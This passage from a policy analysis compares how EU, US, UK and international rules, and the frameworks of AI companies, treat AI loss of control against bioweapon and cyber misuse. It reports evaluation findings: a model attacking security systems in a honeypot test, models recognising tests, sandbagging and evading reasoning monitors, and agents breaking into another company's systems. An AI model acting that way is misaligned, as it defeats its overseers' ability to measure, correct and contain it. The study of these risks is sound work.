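The European Commission's first proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU added them during negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared. Recital 110 of the final act, adopted in 2024, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The phrase about control comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed at an AI safety summit in November 2023. The EU put loss of control into the text of the act without first making it a crime.

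A recital explains a law but creates no duties, and the act's binding definition of "systemic risk" is broader. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It names neither bioweapons nor loss of control, and the test of foreseeability again applies to both.

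Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the act. The code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers, according to the European Commission.

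CSET lists four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description is much clearer than the undefined phrase in the American laws, and it applies even if no one has died.

In some places, the Code covers loss of control in more detail than weapons. Its list of 14 model capabilities that could create systemic risk has one entry for CBRN weapons and one for offensive cyber capabilities. At least five entries concern control, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. A separate list of harmful tendencies includes misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories must report serious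 cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

The *Code of Practice* (unofficial edition by Zacherl, 2025) also requires signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify and work out how each risk could come about. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed. If people neglect dangers they have no scenario for, this requirement is a sensible remedy. But the experiment by Sherman and colleagues suggests that it could also backfire if engineers who cannot describe a convincing loss of control then rate the risk too low.

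The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The EU's AI Office can enforce them for new models from 2026 and for older ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices rather than requiring companies to manage their risks. The original bans, which took effect in February 2025, included social scoring, harmful manipulation, recognising emotions at work or school, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limits for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

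Neither AI-assisted bioweapons nor loss of control is on the list of banned practices. Vividness can't explain this, because a bioweapon attack is easier to picture than a system that infers employees' emotions. Each banned practice is something that a company, public body or other user chooses to do with AI and that an inspector can recognise. Nobody chooses to lose control of a model, so a ban on that outcome would achieve little. A legislature could still ban a choice that makes it more likely, such as training a model without a way to shut it down. SB 1047 would have come close to doing this.

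Whether sexual deepfakes or loss of control is treated more strictly depends on the type of law. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess. It includes non-consensual intimate images, along with concentration of power, in a list of examples that companies should draw on when looking for further risks. Article 5 bans nudification apps but has no provision on loss of control.

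The act does address control in more familiar settings. Article 14 requires that people be able to use a "stop" button or something similar to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. This duty, which does not apply yet, deals with a person who notices a faulty result and intervenes. That is much easier to picture than a model that resists being stopped.

### The laws side by side

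In the table, "threshold" means the amount of harm in the law's main definition.

| Law | Risk and wording | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's deepfake law | Deepfakes: falsified intimate images | None | Do not share them | 1 year in jail | July 2019 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Deepfakes: intimate images without consent | None | Do not publish; platforms remove within 48 hours | 2 years in prison, or 3 for images of minors | Signed May 2025 |
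| EU AI Act, bans | Deepfakes: nudification apps | No figure | Outright ban | €35 million or 7% of turnover | December 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks, also $500 million | No release if the risk is unreasonable; audits | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Loss of control: crimes under limited oversight | Mass casualties or $500 million | Same, plus ability to shut down | Same | Same |
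| SB 53 | Misuse: expert-level CBRN help | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Framework; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Loss of control: evading control of developer or user | Same, but lower for incident reports | Same, plus plans for models that circumvent oversight | Same | Same |
| RAISE Act | Both: same wording as SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
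| SB 315 | Both: same wording as SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in RAISE, plus yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Misuse: CBRN and cyber offence | No figure | Assess, reduce and report | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applied August 2025 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Loss of control: inability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No figure | Same | Same | Same |

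Laws addressed loss of control later than deepfakes, by about six years in the United States. But every frontier-model law in the table that took effect introduced loss of control and bioweapons at the same time. The only sign of a delay between those two is in California, where the 2024 bill named CBRN weapons but evading control did not appear until a year later.

The statutes do not show that the rules on loss of control are weaker than those on misuse. The fines are the same, and the American laws require reports of some control failures that hurt nobody. A defender of the claim that easily pictured risks are regulated first could reply that the same wording gives less protection against loss of control, which is harder to test for, and that the laws leave most decisions about testing to the companies.

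Another claim is that loss of control enters law only after legislators define it in terms of familiar crimes, deaths and dollar losses. SB 1047's definition and SB 53's clause on murder and theft fit this claim well, but evading control is not a crime, and the EU's Code requires neither a crime nor a death. The American figures for deaths and damage also apply to bioweapons. Legislators seem to have used them because a court can count deaths and dollars whatever the cause, which made both risks legible to the state, in Scott's sense.

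The two risks differ most clearly in how older law treats them. Since 1990, US federal law has allowed life imprisonment for anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, whether or not a chatbot helped. The man in the pathogen scenario would face that sentence even if no state had passed a law on AI. But if copies of a model weakened their own monitoring, there might be nobody to charge. Apart from any lawsuits over the damage, the company could be fined up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, and only if it had broken its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something.

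## Which risks did governments act on by executive order and guidance?

The frontier-model laws put bioweapons and loss of control in the same definitions and gave them the same starting dates. Executive orders and official guidance show officials' priorities more directly, because they often require a particular agency to complete a specific task by a set date. In the United States, they prioritised the risks of bioweapons and cyberattacks from the start, ahead of loss of control. By June 2026, the main order on frontier models dealt only with cyberattacks.

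### Three dangers in one order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

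- making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The president therefore named evasion of control at the same time as weapons, almost two years before California named it in SB 53. But the order's section on safety and security assigned much more work on some of the three dangers than on others. The table lists the main tasks, with deadlines counted from the date of the order unless noted.

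| Danger | Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Assess how AI could help people make these weapons, and recommend rules | Homeland Security | 180 days |
| CBRN | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | 120 days |
| CBRN | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | White House science office | 180 days |
| CBRN | Make screening a condition of research funding | Agencies that fund life sciences | 180 days after the framework |
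| Cyber | Propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Commerce | 90 days |
| Cyber | Assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, including cyberattacks | Agencies responsible for each sector | 90 days, then yearly |
| Cyber | Try out AI tools that find flaws in government software | Defense and Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Evasion of control | No task of its own | None | None |

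One item in a reporting rule came closest to a task on evasion. Companies that developed dual-use models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Until official testing guidance existed, each company's report had to include any tests it had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

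The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations for most models, but at 10^23, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was sensible because a small specialised model can be dangerous in biology, while no comparable class of small models specialises in escaping control. The order also counted a model as dual-use even if it had safeguards to stop "users from taking advantage" of its dangerous abilities, which implies that the danger comes from a user.

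DNA screening shows why it was easier to write tasks for biology. Biologists can order stretches of DNA from companies that make them. Before shipping an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The resulting framework covered both checks, record-keeping, and reports of suspicious orders to the FBI, according to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. It built on guidelines the health department had already issued. A condition on federal grants would not have bound the man in the pathogen scenario, but he might have had to buy from a company that screened everyone.

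Nobody had a similar checkpoint ready for a model that deceives its overseers. Under Kingdon's theory, we would expect officials to assign tasks for the danger that already had a solution, even if they found both dangers equally easy to picture. The order calls biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure some of the "most pressing" security risks but does not explain why.

In its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the Biden White House told the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to seek to test at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days and if the companies cooperated. The tests had to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. This is the clearest American instruction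 on loss of control from the period. But the White House also told the National Security Agency to build classified tests for cyber threats and the Department of Energy to build them for nuclear threats, and it gave no agency an equivalent job on autonomy.

### Guidance that needs a culprit

Biden's order also asked NIST for guidelines on managing the risks of dual-use models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft known as NIST AI 800-1, quotes the order's definition of these models in full, including the clause on evading control. But the draft covers only deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. One appendix applies the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and another to cyberattacks.

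The method would be hard to apply to loss of control. Under the method, a developer should write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, where in that chain the model would help, and what the harm would be. For the model that weakens human review to pass its checks, the developer could not identify who might misuse it.

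A guide to misuse can reasonably leave out other risks, and the institute mentions other NIST guidance for them. But the draft does undermine the argument that loss of control had to wait because the evidence was too poor. In it, the institute warns that test results on misuse may not carry over to the real world, that developers struggle to imitate real attackers, and that safeguards are brittle. Uuk and colleagues raised the first of these problems about the evidence on loss of control. The institute still wrote voluntary guidelines for misuse and advised developers to allow for the uncertainty.

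### What a new president kept

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's policy as an attempt "to paralyze this industry". That objection applied to every danger in the order, but his officials took up some of them again.

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, brought back DNA screening in a stricter form. It recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that the government enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' assurances. It also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, naming cyberattacks and weapons. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that Biden's memorandum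 had a similar provision on testing. But the plan's passage on testing does not name autonomy, which the memorandum had listed beside cyber and biological risks.

The plan does discuss control as a research topic. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, and it proposes a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Although this research could also help to prevent a loss of control, the plan presents it as a way to make AI more useful to the armed forces, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

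In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center's testing priority as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is the most direct official reason on record for prioritizing these dangers, and it concerns the evidence for them rather than how easy they are to picture. But demonstrability doesn't clearly separate them from other risks. Testers can show that a model deceives its overseers in an experiment, just as they can show that a model answers questions about pathogens, and neither result demonstrates a catastrophe.

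In his statement, Lutnick also tells the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The statement therefore covers hidden misbehaviour that a rival state might have planted, but not hidden misbehaviour that a model developed in training at an American company. This is some of the better evidence in these documents that a human culprit matters, although any security agency would worry about sabotage by a rival.

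The center, which has since changed its name again, may do broader work than its remit describes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features a research post about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, but it still has the 2025 list of demonstrable risks.

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is narrower than earlier measures. The head of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises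 a mandatory licence.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, lists nine tasks from the order, all of which concern cybersecurity. They include setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days and strengthening the defences of government networks. The Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much stronger step than anything in the order.

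This order does not mention bioweapons, though they are at least as easy to picture as a cyberattack, so ease of picturing can't explain why it covered one and not the other. It probably mattered more that a model with advanced cyber capabilities already existed and that the government had agencies whose job was to deal with hacking.

A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers would fall outside the definition. The cyber tests still offer some indirect protection, because a model trying to escape would probably need to break into computers. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents. If an agent broke in without anyone asking it to, prosecutors would have no obvious defendant.

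Three days later, a presidential memorandum required that AI systems adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. As in the Action Plan, the government wanted the AI tools it used to be controllable.

### Britain's change of name

Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, started with a wider scope. Its stated goal was to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", eWeek reports. In early 2024, it advertised for someone to lead its evaluations of loss of control, starting with self-replication and uncontrolled self-improvement.

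In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the change met "public expectations" of such a body, and he announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

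Every danger on Kyle's first list involves a human wrongdoer. But near the end of the letter, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain must not ignore them. Ten days earlier, in a speech in Munich, he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He seems to have led with the dangers he expected people to recognise and kept the risks from the models themselves in the programme.

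The AI Security Institute's research fits that reading. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas, including autonomous systems. For that area, the institute built 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing. Researchers also use fault trees to map the ways control could fail. Slovic and colleagues used the same type of diagram to show how easily people overlook missing causes.

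Britain's AI Security Institute did more work on loss of control than its name or ministers' speeches suggested, but that work still lagged behind the rest. A job notice with a March 2026 deadline described the field's risk models for loss of control as "far less developed" than those for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

### International texts that bind nobody

Two days after Biden signed his order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of substantial risks from intentional misuse and from unintended issues of control, which the EU later named in Recital 110. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so even here the examples were familiar ones. The declaration created no duties for companies, but the signatories supported a shared scientific effort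 to understand the risks.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and left each company to decide which severe risks to cover. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named the risk that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons and the risk that it could be able or inclined to evade human oversight, including by deception and self-replication. The ministers planned to work on common thresholds for the following summit, in Paris, but that summit adopted none.

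China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is guidance and sets no penalties. One of its principles is preventing loss of control, which it treats as a possible threat to human survival. Its English text also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which most Western documents would call misuse.

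### Why Bletchley led to institutes

A danger can evidently reach the top of government without a vivid example. The Bletchley summit presented heads of government with the possibility of AI escaping human control before any AI had done so. The warnings had come from prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies, whose statement on extinction appeared five months before the summit. Biologists at Asilomar had similarly raised a danger in their own field before any accident. In García Martínez's experience, many British lawmakers also accepted the warning on authority.

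Britain did not follow the warning with rules. In a speech days before the summit, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, a danger he described as extreme but unlikely, and to which research was the natural response.

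Governments also had practical reasons to act this way. A text that both the United States and China would sign could not demand much. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, which Sunak could turn into an institute without a new law. No company had to change its products. As with recombinant DNA, the first step was easy and within the government's existing powers, but no funding agency could withhold grants from the laboratories doing the risky work.

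The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules on either loss of control or bioweapons. The two risks differed in what each country already had at home to deal with them. American officials could give work on pathogens to Homeland Security, the health department and the agencies that fund biology, and could build on earlier screening guidelines. For loss of control, they had a new institute that depended on companies' cooperation and still had to work out what to test.

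## Which risks do AI companies set thresholds for?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three published their frameworks before any law required them.

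AI companies understand AI far better than most legislators do. If they also treat loss of control less strictly than bioweapons, ignorance of the technology can't be the main reason for the difference.

### What the first versions promised

From the start, all three companies had a threshold for something close to loss of control. Anthropic planned to test for early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Google DeepMind set a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. OpenAI rated its models on CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and "model autonomy", according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The companies introduced thresholds for autonomy and biological weapons at the same time, and the frontier-model laws later covered both dangers together too.

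The companies also made firm promises covering both. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune reports.

The thresholds for autonomy concerned what a model could do, and a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to try. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the company's first version for having only one sentence on alignment.

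All three companies later replaced or downgraded these thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic made automating AI research its main threshold for autonomy. Google DeepMind dropped its threshold for self-copying in February 2025. That April, OpenAI divided "model autonomy" into parts and kept strict rules for only one.

### OpenAI's entry test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical. OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards.

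OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be measurable and plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

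The criterion of plausibility comes close to making imaginability a condition of entry. OpenAI put four abilities related to loss of control in a weaker group of "research categories":

- carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it

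OpenAI said it made autonomy and replication research categories because its accounts of how they would cause harm were not yet mature enough. Research categories have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI promises to study them and develop tests, and some findings affect models that have already reached High in a tracked category. For example, if such a model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still work. A model that was good at deception but poor at biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger any requirements, because it would not reach High in any tracked category.

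Other choices fit badly with the idea that companies prioritise risks that are easy to picture. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also only a research category, although few dangers are more familiar. This may be because some of the information needed to test for them is classified. OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether, although most people can imagine a flood of fake political messages. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes, but is unconvinced by, the company's argument that many of these problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not meet its criteria for severe harm.

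OpenAI brought back manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet regulatory obligations. The framework sets risk tiers for the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice always requires companies to assess, including these two. Regulators seem to have gotten OpenAI to cover two risks that its own criteria had excluded.

### Misalignment gets a threshold

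Google DeepMind added misalignment to the second version of its framework in February 2025, setting two levels of what it called instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out that it will undermine human control. As a safeguard, the company proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. That monitoring would no longer be enough at the second level, where the company had only a plan for more research.

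In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its precautions against misalignment to models that could greatly speed up AI research, but still described its approach as exploratory. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The last applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested. This is nearly the same as the scenario in which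 copies of a model weaken human review of their work.

The table compares the three companies' treatment of each risk.

| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds, tests and named safeguards | Thresholds, tests and named safeguards | Threshold, tests and safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Thresholds, tests, and safeguards against misuse, theft and some misalignment | Threshold, tests and safeguards |
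| Automated AI research | Threshold and tests; records of all critical development work, and alignment checks | Thresholds and tests; at High, only security against theft | Thresholds and tests; security, and precautions against misalignment |
| Misalignment | Threshold; assessment of abilities and tendencies; published analysis of the risk | No threshold; research on tests | Exploratory thresholds and tests; monitoring at the first level only |
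| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | Dropped | Threshold, with tests at an early stage |

Every company in the table has a threshold, a test and a required safeguard for biological weapons. For misalignment, the safeguard is usually the weakest of the three. Anthropic promises to protect against people who want help with weapons by using classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find gaps, and security against theft. For misaligned systems, it promises to publish reports every three to six months on their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that leads towards a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

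Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. This is another exception to the pattern, since its models are very good at hacking and the danger is easy to picture. The company handles this risk under other policies.

Companies have weakened some of their promises for every risk. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped the unconditional version in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

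Naver, a South Korean internet company, used a different order in its 2024 framework, which lists loss of control first and misuse second. It describes loss of control as a severe disempowerment of humanity. Naver planned to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Its framework shows that a company can start from loss of control without waiting for an accident or a law. But Naver's models were well behind the leading American ones, so it was unlikely to have to act on either risk soon.

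### Thresholds that models have reached

A threshold matters only if a company acts when a model reaches it. The table lists the main cases at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons, not ruled out | Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse |
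| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High, cybersecurity and biology | Stronger versions of the same |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Delay, isolation, and protection against misuse and misalignment |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | More monitoring and alignment checks |

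The first safeguards that AI companies activated all concerned biology. OpenAI, for example, activated them for ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm. Safeguards for High cyber capability came next, first for a specialised coding model in February 2026 and then for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

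None of these thresholds is defined as loss of control, but the last two come close. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for signs of misalignment.

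OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and explained that the safeguards had to cover both criminals, who could use the model to attack well-protected systems, and a misaligned model, which could attack them on its own. OpenAI therefore gave the released product a second set of monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

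So in practice, the strictest precautions against a misaligned model followed from a threshold for hacking. This was partly by design. According to the 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework, cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that can break into computers could also escape the ones that contain it, and OpenAI warned in the framework that this could compromise its ability to track every other risk. An incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, also influenced the safeguards.

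In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. At that level, the framework requires only security against theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he doubts these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a case on misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but found this harder to rule out than before and disliked how subjective the assessment had become. It published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

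### Measuring help and measuring tendency

One reason companies have firmer rules for weapons is that they can measure how much a model helps a person. In an uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

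Suppose 100 people with a basic scientific education attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs skills similar to those for a dangerous one, and half of them can use the model. If 10 of the 50 without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The researchers can measure this without understanding how the model produces its answers.

Real trials give less clear results. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. But a good plan may not lead to success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed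 the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Companies also base biological ratings partly on tests without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, the model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, it developed new methods for computational biology, and in the third, it planned laboratory work on harmless organisms in a simulation. All three measure the model's skill, so the company has to judge how much that skill would help a real attacker.

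Measuring loss of control requires another quantity. For a model that acts on its own, the risk on any occasion depends on:

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

The risk that a model escapes depends on both its propensity, meaning its tendency to do something harmful when it has the opportunity, and its ability. Tests of ability address only the second. Misuse also depends on intent, since somebody must want to build a weapon, but companies don't test for that. They assume that such people exist because there have been some in the past. They have no similar record from which to estimate how often a model would try to escape.

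OpenAI's "honeypot" test of Astra is an example of how to measure propensity. Researchers gave models very difficult hacking exercises and left them the tempting shortcut of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the exercises.

The difference between the two models is large and probably real, but the zero is hard to interpret. If a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is a lot for a product that people use millions of times a day. And the conditions may not be the same, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. If it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at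 a rate p in the others, then:

measured rate = (1 − r) × p

If a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in half of the rest, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be only 5 per cent. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 50 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that a new model is safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

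Measurements of misuse risk can also be wrong, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform and make its biological skills look weaker than they are. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when researchers told it to. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 may have done it in its biological tests, some of which gave slightly lower scores than before. If he is right, companies can trust their measurements of misuse risk only when they can trust the model's behaviour during the test.

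OpenAI tests propensity at length. The contents page of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists about 50 pages on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. But these chapters are separate from the one on the framework's thresholds, and the framework has no published score at which a model would count as too misaligned to release.

### Twelve frameworks scored

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

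| Area | Best practice across companies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
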